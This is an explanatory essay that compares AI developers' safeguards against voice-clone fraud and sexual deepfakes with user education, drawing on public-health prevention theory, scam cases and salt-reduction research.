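# When developer safeguards reduce harm from AI misuse more than user education does

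## What developer controls and user education each try to do

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm, for instance to defraud someone or turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. The large scientific assessment summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* distinguishes this malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and from the broader harms of wide deployment.

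A developer-side control, or upstream safeguard, is a measure that the maker of an AI model or product builds in or runs to reduce harm, such as refusing certain requests or closing an abuser's account. User education, also known as literacy, consists of teaching, training or warnings that help people recognise and resist AI-related harm. It works downstream, once the tool exists and usually once somebody has misused it. Most specialists recommend both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made "societal resilience" a separate pillar of its agenda because misuse incidents had risen steeply and prevention is hard. Still, money and legal duties have to be allocated, and epidemiologists have argued for decades over a similar choice between changing the products and surroundings that make people ill and advising people to live differently.

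### A cloned-voice call, step by step

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number one morning in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. She called her daughter only after going to the grocery store where the supposed kidnappers had promised to release her. Her daughter had been at work the whole time. Del Mastro was the target of the misuse, meaning the person the misuser aims at, and had not used AI herself.

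Suppose the callers used a commercial cloning service. The developer's first chance to stop them was during training. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this does little to prevent misuse of voice cloning. The US Federal Trade Commission points out that developers generally build cloning systems on large collections of real people's speech, and the same ability that lets a kidnapper copy a daughter's voice also lets a patient regain the voice she lost to illness. The developer then chose how to release the model. A hosted service runs on the company's own computers, so the company can check each request. If a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it loses control of every later step.

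On a hosted service, the callers would have had to open an account, and the company could have asked who they were. They then needed a sample of the daughter's voice. Three seconds of audio can be enough. The security firm McAfee got an 85% match from a clip that short, Arshad reports, and scammers take such clips from Instagram and TikTok. Before cloning a voice, a company can require proof of consent, for example by having the speaker read a new script aloud in real time. Consumer Reports, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of six firms took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Those four only required users to tick a box saying they had the legal right to clone the voice.

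The callers also had to enter the words for the clone to speak. Consumer Reports wants companies to block phrases common in scams, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Such a filter would have had little to block in this case. By Del Mastro's account, the daughter's voice said that she loved her mother, that she was sorry and that she was scared, which are lines that could appear in any radio play. The man on the phone talked about the cartel and demanded the money himself. The company might have protected later targets by spotting a pattern and closing the account, but that would have been too late for this family.

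Once the recording left the service, only other people could stop the scam. A phone company could have screened the call. *Fighting Back Against Harmful Voice Cloning* (The Sun Times News) describes one winning idea from an FTC contest on voice cloning, software that scores incoming audio for "liveness" in two-second pieces. A clerk at a wire-transfer counter could have asked what the money was for. Del Mastro could also have hung up and called her daughter, roughly as the FTC (2023) had advised in a leaflet on family-emergency scams. When she finally did, the call settled the matter at once. The man had delayed that call by telling her not to speak, asking whether anyone was with her, and ordering her to go immediately.

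Phone screening and alert clerks can also prevent fraud, though they are neither developer controls nor education of the target. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes "capability-modifying" measures, which change the AI, from "adaptation", which covers everything society does once a capability has spread: avoiding its harmful use, defending against the first harm, and remedying what follows. User education is only one part of adaptation, so evidence that developer controls prevent more fraud than education does would not show that they prevent more than banks or phone companies could.

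### The main forms of each

Developer-side controls come in half a dozen common forms.

- Data filtering removes material from the training set so that the model never learns from it.
- Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests.
- Filters are separate programs that check requests or outputs and block the forbidden ones.
- Access checks establish who the user is, or whether the owner of a voice has agreed to its cloning.
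- Monitoring and account bans find users who break the rules and shut them out.
- Watermarks and similar marks of origin let someone trace a clip or picture to the product that made it.

The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs uses several of these controls together. Its *Safety* page lists vetting at sign-up, a block on cloning celebrities and other high-risk voices, monitoring by software and human reviewers, and bans for persistent or serious violators. On the same page, the company concedes that its safeguards sometimes block good users and miss bad ones, but it does not say how often. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs and other firms how many users they had banned for scams, how they kept those users from returning, and how many non-consensual clones they had caught only after the clones were made. Without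 such figures, a list of safeguards gives little evidence of how well they work.

User education takes fewer forms than developer controls. Mass campaigns give everyone the same advice. Fiji, for example, has handed out more than 60,000 booklets on online safety (Forbes, Hua and Brimble, 2025, *A Safety by Design Governance Approach to Addressing AI-Facilitated Online Harms*). Courses and drills train specific groups, such as the staff who approve a company's payments. Warnings and labels reach people when they encounter the content.

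User education can teach people to detect a voice clone (by listening for an odd pause) or to verify the caller (by calling back or asking for a code word that only the family knows). Verification is more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases, whereas a code word doesn't depend on how good the clone is.

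Policymakers disagree about how to divide responsibility between companies and users. When the FTC launched its contest, it asked entrants how their ideas would place responsibility on companies and lighten the burden on consumers, and whether that responsibility matched each party's resources, information and power. Forbes and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the behaviour of end users more often drives online harm, that people can easily get round technical safeguards, and that rules written only for developers leave out both perpetrators and victims. Measuring how often safeguards fail would help settle the factual part of this dispute, but not the question of who ought to do the work of preventing harm.

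### Whose literacy is at issue

The person who needs "user education" may not be the one using the AI product. In the Martinez case, the criminals were the users, and someone else needed the education. What education can do depends on who suffers the harm and whether that person's own decision contributes to it.

Fraud depends on the target deciding to send money, and better knowledge could change that decision. But someone who suspects a scam may still be deceived. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong suspected a phishing attempt but paid out about $25.6 million after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person.

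Someone can make a sexual image from a person's photo without the target deciding anything, and she may learn of it only after classmates or colleagues have seen it. The image can humiliate her even if viewers can tell it is fake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about child sexual abuse material, which does harm even when everyone correctly identifies it as AI-generated. The report also cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent. Advising people to keep their photos off the internet asks them to give up a good deal of ordinary life, and friends and schools post pictures too. Education can teach targets where to report an image and how to respond to blackmail, which may limit the later damage. Schools can also teach pupils not to make such images of one another,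 which may well prevent harm, though the pupils being taught are the possible perpetrators and the benefit goes to others.

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or fosters dependence, the user is also the person harmed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several studies have found that products optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous acts. These are borderline cases of misuse, since often nobody intends the harm, but they belong in the comparison because developer controls and user education are again the alternative remedies. Both are aimed at the same person, but developer controls can operate in every conversation, while a teacher is not present. The developer may also have caused the problem through the product's design, in which case it needs to change what the product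 is designed to do, and adding a filter may not be enough.

### Two distinctions from public health

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two prevention strategies. A population strategy slightly lowers everyone's risk, without first identifying who is in danger. A high-risk strategy finds the people in greatest danger and lowers their risk substantially. Rose argued that modest reductions across many people would bring more benefit overall, as Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) recount in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*.

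Adams and colleagues add that population measures differ in how much the people they protect must do. For example, women need folic acid around conception. A health service can print a leaflet recommending supplements, or a government can have millers add folic acid to all wheat flour. For the leaflet to work, a woman must see it, read it, understand it, buy the supplements and take them. If a fifth of women drop out at each step, a rate Adams and colleagues assume purely for illustration, about 33 in 100 complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With fortified flour, women only have to keep eating bread, and at the same dropout rate 80 in 100 complete that single step.

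Fortified flour is a structural measure, meaning it works without any action by the person it protects. The leaflet works only if that person notices it, understands it and acts, which makes it an agentic measure. A family code word is also agentic, because the family must hear of the idea, agree on a word and remember it, and one of them must then think to ask for it while a stranger on the phone is shouting orders.

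Rose's distinction is about how many people a measure covers, and the structural–agentic distinction is about what those people have to do. Together, the two distinctions give four types of measure.

| | Structural | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | AI: a consent check on every cloned voice. Health: folic acid in all wheat flour. | AI: a leaflet urging every household to ring the relative back. Health: a leaflet urging women to take folic acid. |
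| **High-risk** | AI: bans on accounts that have made scam audio. Health: limits on new takeaways near schools. | AI: call-back drills for staff who approve large payments. Health: diet counselling for patients with high blood pressure. |

Adams and colleagues treat both distinctions as continuums. They place limits on takeaways near schools somewhere between high-risk and population approaches, because the rule protects all the children nearby and not only those already in poor health.

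The AI examples also broaden who counts as high-risk in Rose's scheme. In medicine, the high-risk person is normally the patient. With AI misuse, a high-risk measure can single out the people most likely to do harm, as an account ban does, or people likely to suffer it, as a block on cloning celebrities does.

Developer-side safeguards are not always structural, because some work only if the user acts. ElevenLabs, for example, has released a classifier that lets the public check whether its products made a given clip. It would have helped Del Mastro only if she had known about it, recorded the audio and run the test during the call.

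### Why "upstream" does not mean "population-wide"

The word "upstream" comes from a story that the sociologist John McKinlay told, about a rescuer so busy pulling drowning people from a river that he has no time to see who is pushing them in. Its meaning has since broadened. McMahon (2021), in *Framing action to reduce health inequalities*, reviewed 24 articles and found authors using it for industry regulation, higher minimum wages and political advocacy by nurses. McMahon also cites an objection that the story was originally about acting early, before people fall in, not about how large the cause is.

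In AI policy, "upstream" usually describes a position in the chain from a tool's maker to its victim. The FTC, for example, uses "upstream actors" to refer to companies. "Population-wide" describes breadth, and a measure can have either property without the other. A mass leaflet is population-wide but far downstream, while an account ban is upstream but affects only a handful of people. Even a rule that covers everyone can have a narrow effect. *Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* (Campbell, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimum price for alcohol as an example of an upstream policy, and that policy mainly affects the cheap drink that the heaviest drinkers buy.

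Upstream measures are not always population-wide, so Rose's case that population strategies prevent more harm does not show that developer controls do. His reasoning, if it holds, applies to a consent check that every customer must pass. It does not support bans, and on breadth alone it would favour a user-education leaflet.

### What it would mean for one approach to do better

One approach can beat the other by preventing more harm, by preventing each harm at lower cost, or by leaving the remaining harm more fairly distributed. An approach can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Suppose there are 1,000 equally large voice-clone frauds a year. A consent check stops 300 of them and costs $3 million, including the cost of honest users' time and of false refusals, the legitimate requests it blocks. A leaflet campaign stops 50 and costs $100,000. The check prevents six times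 as much fraud, but at $10,000 per case rather than $2,000. Which approach works better depends on which measure matters and on whether a second round of leaflets would stop another 50 frauds or only reach the same readers.

Real comparisons lack even the starting figure. Biometric Update reports that the FBI counted $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025, based on complaints. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that put all US scam losses that year at roughly $68 billion, with AI or a deepfake involved in 12% of the scams. If those scams cost as much as the average one, AI-related losses came to about $8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure. Neither number is firm, because victims often do not know whether a voice was synthetic. There is also no agreed rate for converting sexual images into dollars of fraud, and a single total for "harm prevented" hides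 whatever rate its author chose.

Fairness concerns who bears the residual risk, the harm that remains once a measure is in place. If a campaign's 50 successes all come from households that read official leaflets and have relatives within easy reach, people who live alone face the same danger as before. Developer controls can also protect people unevenly. If a company blocks voice clones of celebrities but requires only a ticked box to clone anyone else, a woman like Del Mastro's daughter has to rely on the honesty of whoever uploads her voice.

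## How the spread of risk decides which strategy prevents more harm

Blocking voice clones of celebrities alone makes sense only if those clones account for most of the harm. Any measure aimed at a chosen group raises the same question of how much of the total harm falls on that group. Geoffrey Rose examined this question in medicine in a 1985 paper. His critics have mostly disagreed with him about how unevenly people share a risk and how well anyone can predict who carries most of it.

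### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose encouraged medical students to ask why this patient got this disease at this time. Doctors usually answer by comparing the sick with the healthy people around them, which misses any cause they share. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would separate the smokers who got it from those who didn't.

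He therefore separated the causes of cases, which explain why one person falls ill and another does not, from the causes of incidence, which explain why a population has many new cases or few. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among middle-aged London civil servants, perhaps for the same mainly genetic reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. A researcher could explain every difference in blood pressure among the civil servants and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

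The same two questions apply to voice fraud. One is why Deborah Del Mastro paid when another mother might have hung up, and the answer would lie in differences between the two women, such as whether each knew to call her daughter back. The other is why one year brings far more cloned-voice calls than another, which would depend on conditions that all households share, such as the price of cloning and whether the services ask for proof of consent. Advice to individuals mainly affects the differences between them. Rose hoped that health education could also change the habits of a whole society, so that people would no longer need to be persuaded one by one, but he thought this would be slow.

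### Many people at small risk

Rose used figures on Down's syndrome and the mother's age to show how a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
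| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

A mother of 45 or over had about 50 times the risk of a mother under 30. Yet mothers under 30 had 51% of the affected births, because they had 78% of all births. Mothers of 40 and over had 1% of all births and 13% of the affected ones. A measure that removed the risk entirely for these older mothers would prevent 13% of cases. Lowering every mother's risk by 13% would prevent the same number. Lowering the risk by a quarter only among mothers under 30 would prevent about as many (0.25 × 51% ≈ 13%).

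The pattern can hold even where some people's risk is extreme. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (Turner, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) re-examined Swedish data on 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. In one group with severe mental illness, more than four in five later died by suicide. But 74.4% of the later suicides were among patients whose first attempt had carried a much lower risk. These patients made up 83.8% of the total, and about a tenth of them died by suicide.

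Small shifts across a whole population can therefore have a large combined effect. Rose used data from Framingham, a long-running American study of heart disease, to calculate that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would cut the deaths attributable to it by about 30%.

He also doubted that doctors could pick out the right patients. In a British heart disease project, 2% of the men had both the usual risk factors and signs of poor blood supply to the heart. Of these men, 22% had a heart attack within five years, against 4% of all the men in the project. But most of them did not, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men.

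Rose's arithmetic doesn't account for how hard it is to achieve a 13% cut for everyone. *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* similarly finds that a small reduction in risk among the healthy majority prevents more suicides than a reduction among the mentally ill. But it adds that this holds in practice only if the majority's risk is at least as feasible to reduce as the risk among the mentally ill.

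### The prevention paradox and the danger of small side effects

For a mother under 30, a 13% cut lowers the risk by only about 0.09 per 1,000, which makes a difference to roughly one such mother in 11,000. Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that does a great deal for a population can do almost nothing for each person who takes part in it.

The paradox makes it hard to persuade people, because most of them would have been fine anyway and they respond better to large, immediate rewards. Rose reported that doctors who began advising all their patients against smoking became discouraged when only 5 or 10% of them stopped. He had better results with men who knew they had a particular reason to stop. He screened some 20,000 London civil servants, selected about 1,500 smokers who showed signs of especially high risk, and arranged counselling for a random half of them.

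For AI misuse, the paradox is a bigger problem for education than for a control built into the product. With a family code word, every household has to prepare for a call that most will never receive. With a consent check, those households don't have to do anything, so their motivation doesn't matter, though everyone who wants to clone a voice has to complete the check.

Rose's most important warning applies to that burden. If the benefit to each person is tiny, a tiny harm can cancel it. He cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The drug seemed to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one patient per thousand each year. A doctor treating a few hundred people might never have noticed. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes public health for accepting Rose's case for treating whole populations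 but forgetting his warnings about it.

Rose more readily trusted measures that remove an abnormal exposure, such as cigarette smoke, than measures that add something new, such as a drug. He thought people who propose adding something should have to produce good evidence that it is safe. A firm that withdraws an app for undressing people in photographs removes an exposure, while one that screens every request to a general-purpose product adds a protection, which introduces errors of its own.

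Suppose a voice-cloning service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a filter blocks 80% of the fraudulent requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It stops 800 frauds and produces 9,990 false refusals, about 12 for every fraud stopped. That may be acceptable if a false refusal means filling in another form, but not if it leaves a patient unable to speak. Mass warnings can do similar harm, since a family that has learned to distrust distressed voices on the phone may hang up on a relative who really needs help.

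### When targeting prevents more

Bruce Charlton criticized Rose's theory itself in 1995. According to a student's summary in UMass Boston's *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, Charlton argued that no direct evidence supported separating the causes of cases from the causes of incidence, and that planning prevention for whole populations would involve government in too much of people's lives. The first objection does not affect the Down's syndrome calculation, which depends only on the size of each group and its risk. The second cannot be settled by counting cases because it concerns what the state may do, and it applies to a compulsory identity check as much as to a tax on salt.

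Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, posed a harder problem. They kept the arithmetic and asked whether risk was really so widespread. In Rose's day, doctors typically gave cholesterol-lowering drugs to people whose cholesterol exceeded a threshold. By 2006 they could combine age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other facts into an estimate of each person's overall risk, which is closer to what Rose himself had recommended. Using a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults, Manuel and colleagues estimated how many deaths from coronary heart disease three strategies would prevent across Canada in ten years:

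- Lowering everyone's cholesterol by 2% would prevent 5,160.
- Giving statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drug, to the 11.1% with high cholesterol would prevent 15,500.
- Giving statins to the 12.9% with high overall risk would prevent 35,800.

The two drug strategies treat nearly the same number of people, but the one based on overall risk prevents more than twice as many deaths. Two-thirds of the people it selects have cholesterol below the older rule's treatment threshold. By contrast, more than half of Canadians aged 20 to 74 had less than a 0.1% chance of dying of coronary heart disease within ten years. They accounted for only 0.5% of the deaths, so even a perfect measure for them would hardly change the total.

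The comparison looks lopsided because it assumes that every patient takes the drugs but that the population strategy achieves only a 2% cut, roughly the fall that a study of 21 countries found over a decade. Manuel and colleagues calculated that targeting by overall risk would still match that cut if only 16% of the patients took their statins.

Capewell (2008) answered no in *Will screening individuals at high risk of cardiovascular events deliver large benefits?* and called the Canadian assumptions "brave". Fewer than half of patients keep taking such drugs long term. The best risk charts are only 60 to 70% accurate for an individual, and even an optimistic combination of drugs leaves more than half of a patient's risk. These are fair objections to the figure of 35,800, but targeting would still prevent more deaths than the 2% cut, since even 40% adherence is well above the 16% needed to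 match it. At half adherence, targeting would prevent about 17,900 deaths on the Canadian figures. A population strategy would have to lower cholesterol by about 7% to match that, if the benefit grows in proportion.

Much depends on how far a country can lower risk across its whole population. *Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies for the primary prevention* (2004) modelled middle-aged British men and found that 10% reductions in average cholesterol and blood pressure could cut major cardiovascular disease by 45%. Intensive drug treatment of the 6% of men at highest risk would cut it by at most 11%, and treatment of the top 26% by 34%. Manuel and colleagues objected that 10% seemed optimistic, because neither community programmes nor large industrial populations had managed it. They also objected that the British model left out people who already had heart disease,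 who accounted for 35% of the deaths predicted in Canada. Rod Jackson, who debated against Capewell, made a similar point about feasibility. According to bpac, he calculated that treating people at high risk could cut events by 10% over ten years even if half of them did not take their drugs, whereas everybody else would have to lower their own risk by about 20% to achieve as much. In response, Capewell looked to law instead of advice, citing Denmark's ban on trans fats.

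Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008), in *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*, accounted for side effects when comparing the two strategies. They simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of cardiovascular disease. Treating all of them with a moderately intensive measure prevented 1.87 million events, such as heart attacks, over five years. Treating only the quarter at highest overall risk prevented 1.56 million. But the population strategy treated 62 people for each event prevented, compared with 19 for targeting. If the treatment caused even a small amount of harm, targeting was much better, because the population strategy exposes so many more people to that harm. Less accurate risk predictions reduced targeting's advantage only slightly. Zulman and colleagues concluded that a population strategy can be an excellent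 choice if it has almost no adverse effects.

Heart disease may be an unusually favourable case for targeting, however, because age and a few measurements predict it fairly well. By contrast, Turner and colleagues report that even machine-learning models miss a quarter to a half of suicides. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* sensibly concludes that the best strategy depends on the disease, the distribution of its risk factors and the chance of achieving the desired reduction. By the same reasoning, different forms of AI misuse may need different strategies. Misuse also involves two distributions, because offenders differ in how much harm they do and targets differ in how much they suffer.

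### How victims are spread

How concentrated the risk is depends on whether one counts dollars lost or people deceived. The deepfake video call in Hong Kong cost about $25.6 million, as much as some 4,700 losses the size of Del Mastro's $5,400. If a few payments that large make up much of the money lost, the risk in dollars is concentrated among staff who approve large transfers. An employer can identify and train those people, but the training would make almost no difference to the number of people deceived.

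Among households, earlier victims are the obvious candidates for a high-risk strategy. Rose observed that the best predictor of serious disease is often a minor disease the patient already has, and an earlier loss to a scammer may be a comparable sign. Suppose that 2% of adults have lost money before and that they suffer 10% of this year's losses. Their risk is five times the average, but protecting them perfectly would prevent only 10% of the losses, and cutting everyone else's losses by 11% would prevent as much. If they instead suffered half of the losses, everyone else would need complete protection to match what targeting could achieve. A fraud survey can distinguish these cases only if it includes questions about earlier losses and how large they were.

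Even in the favourable case, victims get help only after their first loss, and somebody has to find them. Rose noted that the people who respond to a screening invitation are often those least at risk. A bank that has seen the earlier payment is better placed to find past victims than a leaflet campaign that relies on them to come forward.

Generative AI may make it cheaper to reach individual users. In *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) describe systems that infer a person's circumstances from what they write and tailor advice to them at almost no cost per message. They argue that such a system can still act only through the individual. It can tell a drinker that alcohol is easy to buy nearby, but it cannot close a shop. Likewise, a tailored scam warning might persuade a widower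 living alone to ring his son back, but it would leave the scammer's account open. Dockweiler and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that successful individual tools may draw effort away from addressing structural causes.

Identifying the people at risk is also of limited use if nothing can be done to help them. Rose made this point about screening, which identifies many people who have a somewhat raised risk but no suitable treatment. Targets of sexual deepfakes can do little to prevent them, so a school that correctly predicted which pupils would be targeted would mainly learn whom to support afterwards.

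### How offenders are spread

Lowering blood pressure helps most people at least a little, but most customers of a voice-cloning service presumably have no intention of defrauding anyone. Checking all of them therefore inconveniences the honest majority to stop a minority, rather than slightly reducing each customer's risk of offending. Zulman and colleagues found that small side effects matter most in this situation.

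Whether the company could leave most users alone depends on how many harmful clips each offender makes. On a service with 100,000 accounts, users might make 1,000 scam clips a month. If 20 accounts make 800 of those clips, the company can remove up to 80% of the problem by banning those 20, without affecting other users. If 1,000 accounts make one clip each, bans would prevent almost nothing, because each offender has already made their only clip by the time the company detects it, and only a check before the first clip would help.

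Organised fraud probably resembles the service with 20 busy accounts, since criminals who find a method that works have every reason to repeat it. A pupil who makes one sexual image of one classmate is closer to the other extreme. The pupil may have no record that a company could act on, and a single image can do severe damage. Rose's reasoning applies fairly strongly here, because many people who are each unlikely to offend can together cause much of the harm, and a product that cannot make the image stops all of them at once.

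People often resist this reasoning even when they accept it in principle. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who praised Rose in a talk and afterwards complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why anyone bothered with people like his friend when there were boy-racers about. John thinks this reaction is not simply irrational, because we have ethical reasons to care about those at the greatest risk as well as about the overall result, and the two can conflict. Honest customers who have to prove their identity will make much the same complaint, and with better reason, because they have done nothing wrong, whereas the friend was speeding.

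Account records can also mislead a company about how concentrated the harm is. One gang may run several hundred accounts, so harm from a few people can look like harm from many. Offenders also respond to what a company does, so banning 20 accounts removes 80% of the scam clips only if the people behind them don't return. The figures on bans that Senator Hassan requested from voice-cloning firms would supply part of the necessary evidence. A count of harmful clips per offender, with accounts linked where they share a payment card or device, would supply much of the rest.

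### A formula for comparing measures

The considerations so far fit into one calculation:

share of harm prevented = coverage × efficacy × persistence × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of the harm in question that a measure can reach. Efficacy is the share of that reachable harm the measure initially stops, and persistence is the share of this initial effect that lasts over the period considered. Displacement is the share of the blocked harm that happens anyway through another tool or route. The result is a gross figure, before any deduction for false refusals or people's time.

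Coverage is the share of harm, not of people, that a measure reaches, so it depends on how risk is spread. Mothers aged 40 and over had 1% of births but 13% of cases, so a measure for them alone would have a coverage of 13%. If it worked perfectly, it would prevent 13% of cases, the same as a measure that covered all mothers with an efficacy of 13%. A high-risk strategy needs risk to be concentrated enough to give it good coverage of the harm, while a population strategy needs a worthwhile effect on people whose risk is already low.

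Here is an invented comparison between a developer-side control and a training programme, both aimed at the same type of fraud.

| | Coverage | Efficacy | Persistence | Displacement | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-side control | 60% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 24% |
| Training | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0% | 5% |

The control blocks 48% of the harm (0.6 × 0.8), but half of that happens anyway through other tools, so it prevents 24%. Training reaches half of the harm, stops a fifth of what it reaches, and loses half of its effect as people forget, so it prevents 5%. With these numbers, the control prevents nearly five times as much harm. To match it with the same reach and the same rate of forgetting, training would initially have to stop 96% of the harm it reaches.

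The two approaches prevent the same amount of harm when displacement reduces the control's 48% to training's 5%. If *d* is the share of blocked frauds that happen anyway, then 0.48 × (1 − *d*) = 0.05, so *d* is about 0.90. If people never forgot their training, it would prevent 10% of the harm, and the two would tie when *d* is about 0.79.

Assuming that training displaces no fraud is generous to training. A person who has learned to call back is protected whichever cloning tool the scammer uses, but the scammer can call another household. If half of the frauds that trained people resist lead to equal losses elsewhere, training prevents 2.5%, and the point at which the two strategies tie rises to about 95%.

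Adding the two results would overstate how much harm the measures prevent together. The control leaves 76% of the harm. If training works equally well on what remains, it prevents 5% of that, or 3.8% of the original total, which brings the combined reduction to 27.8%.

Average displacement can also hide differences between offenders. Suppose that casual offenders and organised criminals each cause half of the harm, and that the control has the same coverage and efficacy against both. Suppose also that 10% of the casual offenders' blocked harm happens by another route, compared with 90% of the organised criminals'. Average displacement is still 50%, and the control still prevents 24% of the total harm. But it prevents about 43% of the casual offenders' harm and only 4.8% of the organised criminals', slightly less than the 5% that training prevents.

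## What public health found when it compared changed products with advice

Several countries have tried to reduce the same harm both by changing a product and by advising the people who use it, so public health researchers can compare the measured results. Salt is a well-studied example. Adults in rich countries eat about 10 g or more a day, at least twice the World Health Organization's recommended maximum. The excess raises blood pressure, which increases the risk of stroke and heart disease. A government can ask people to eat less salt. It can also get manufacturers to put less in their food, which nutritionists call reformulation.

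### The salt review

*Systematic review of dietary salt reduction policies* (Hyseni, Elliot-Green and colleagues, 2017) compared these and other measures across 70 studies, of which 49 reported observed results and 21 used models to predict effects. The reviewers arranged the measures by how much each depends on the individual, from personal dietary advice at one end to regulation and taxes at the other, and treated combined programmes separately.

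| Measure | Typical change in daily salt intake | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term advice to individuals | −2 g | Trials |
| Short-term advice to individuals | −0.6 g | Trials |
| Workplace programmes | +0.5 g | One of three trials |
| School programmes | −0.7 g | Trials |
| Community counselling | −0.3 g | Trials |
| Media campaigns | −0.1 g | Mostly models |
| Food labels | −0.4 g | Models and two weak studies |
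| Voluntary reformulation | −0.8 g | Models |
| Mandatory reformulation | −1.45 g | Models |
| Taxes | −0.3 g | Models |
| Combined national programmes | −4 g in Finland and Japan, −3 g in Turkey, −1.3 g in the UK | National surveys over time |

Hyseni and colleagues concluded that changing the food generally achieves more than asking people to change what they eat. Mandatory reformulation cuts intake about 14 times as much as a media campaign. But long-term advice cuts it more than mandatory reformulation does, and taxes cut it no more than community counselling.

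Some of these oddities have simple explanations. The workplace figure comes from an American trial of a low-fat vegan diet, in which participants reported eating more salt than before. The other two workplace trials found falls of 1.2 g and 3.9 g, the larger one in a Chinese factory that also treated workers' high blood pressure. Taxes look weak because salt is cheap. In one model, a tax had to raise the price of salty food by 40% to cut consumption by 6%. But in a New Zealand model, a salt tax ranked above mandatory reformulation, so the tax's low place in the table is far from certain.

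The estimated gap between mandatory and voluntary reformulation depends heavily on what the modellers assumed. In one English model, mandatory reformulation lowers salt intake by 1.45 g if manufacturers remove 30% of the salt from their products. If they remove only 10%, intake falls by 0.48 g, the same as the model's figure for a voluntary scheme. Mandatory reformulation does better in this model only because the modellers expected it to make manufacturers remove more salt.

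British experience partly supports that expectation. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency pressed manufacturers to meet salt targets for each type of food, while the government monitored intake and ran public campaigns. Average intake fell from 9.5 g in 2001 to 8.1 g in 2011. In 2010 the government moved to a looser voluntary arrangement, the Responsibility Deal, which Hyseni and colleagues judged ineffective. They think voluntary reformulation may succeed only with political pressure and independent monitoring.

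Salt intake fell most in countries that did several things at once. Finland began in 1978 with media campaigns, compulsory labels and voluntary reformulation. By 2007, men's average intake had fallen from 13 g to 8.3 g and women's from 11 g to 7 g. In Japan, national surveys recorded a fall from 14.5 g in 1972 to 10.6 g in 2010. Both countries started with higher intakes than Britain, and over such long periods people's diets changed for other reasons too.

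Nobody can say how much each part of these programmes contributed. Hyseni and colleagues class Japan's as a combined programme, but one of the reviews they draw on describes its early years as a sustained campaign of public education. The parts may also have strengthened one another. Labels, for example, inform shoppers and give manufacturers a reason to change a recipe before shoppers see a bad score. Adams and colleagues similarly suggest that publicity about fortified flour might lead more women to read the leaflets about folic acid supplements.

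### Why advice does well in a trial and poorly in a population

The 2 g fall came from volunteers whom researchers counselled and followed up. Everyone in the treatment group of such a trial gets the advice, so the trial measures the advice's effect on the people it reaches (efficacy) but not how much of the population it would reach (coverage).

If a health service gave the same counselling to one adult in 20, and each of them ate 2 g less salt, the average for all adults would fall by only 0.1 g, which is no better than a media campaign. To match the 1.45 g from mandatory reformulation, the service would have to counsel nearly three adults in four, and all of them would have to respond as well as the volunteers did. In an Australian model in the review, dietary advice prevented less than 0.5% of the country's burden of heart disease and stroke, compared with 18% for mandatory reformulation.

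The effect of advice also fades. One pooled analysis of trials found that salt intake fell by 2.8 g a day during the first year and by 2 g a day between 13 months and five years, so about 70% of the early effect persisted. Hyseni and colleagues expect advice to have less effect on people who did not volunteer for a trial, many of whom have more pressing worries or less money to spend on food.

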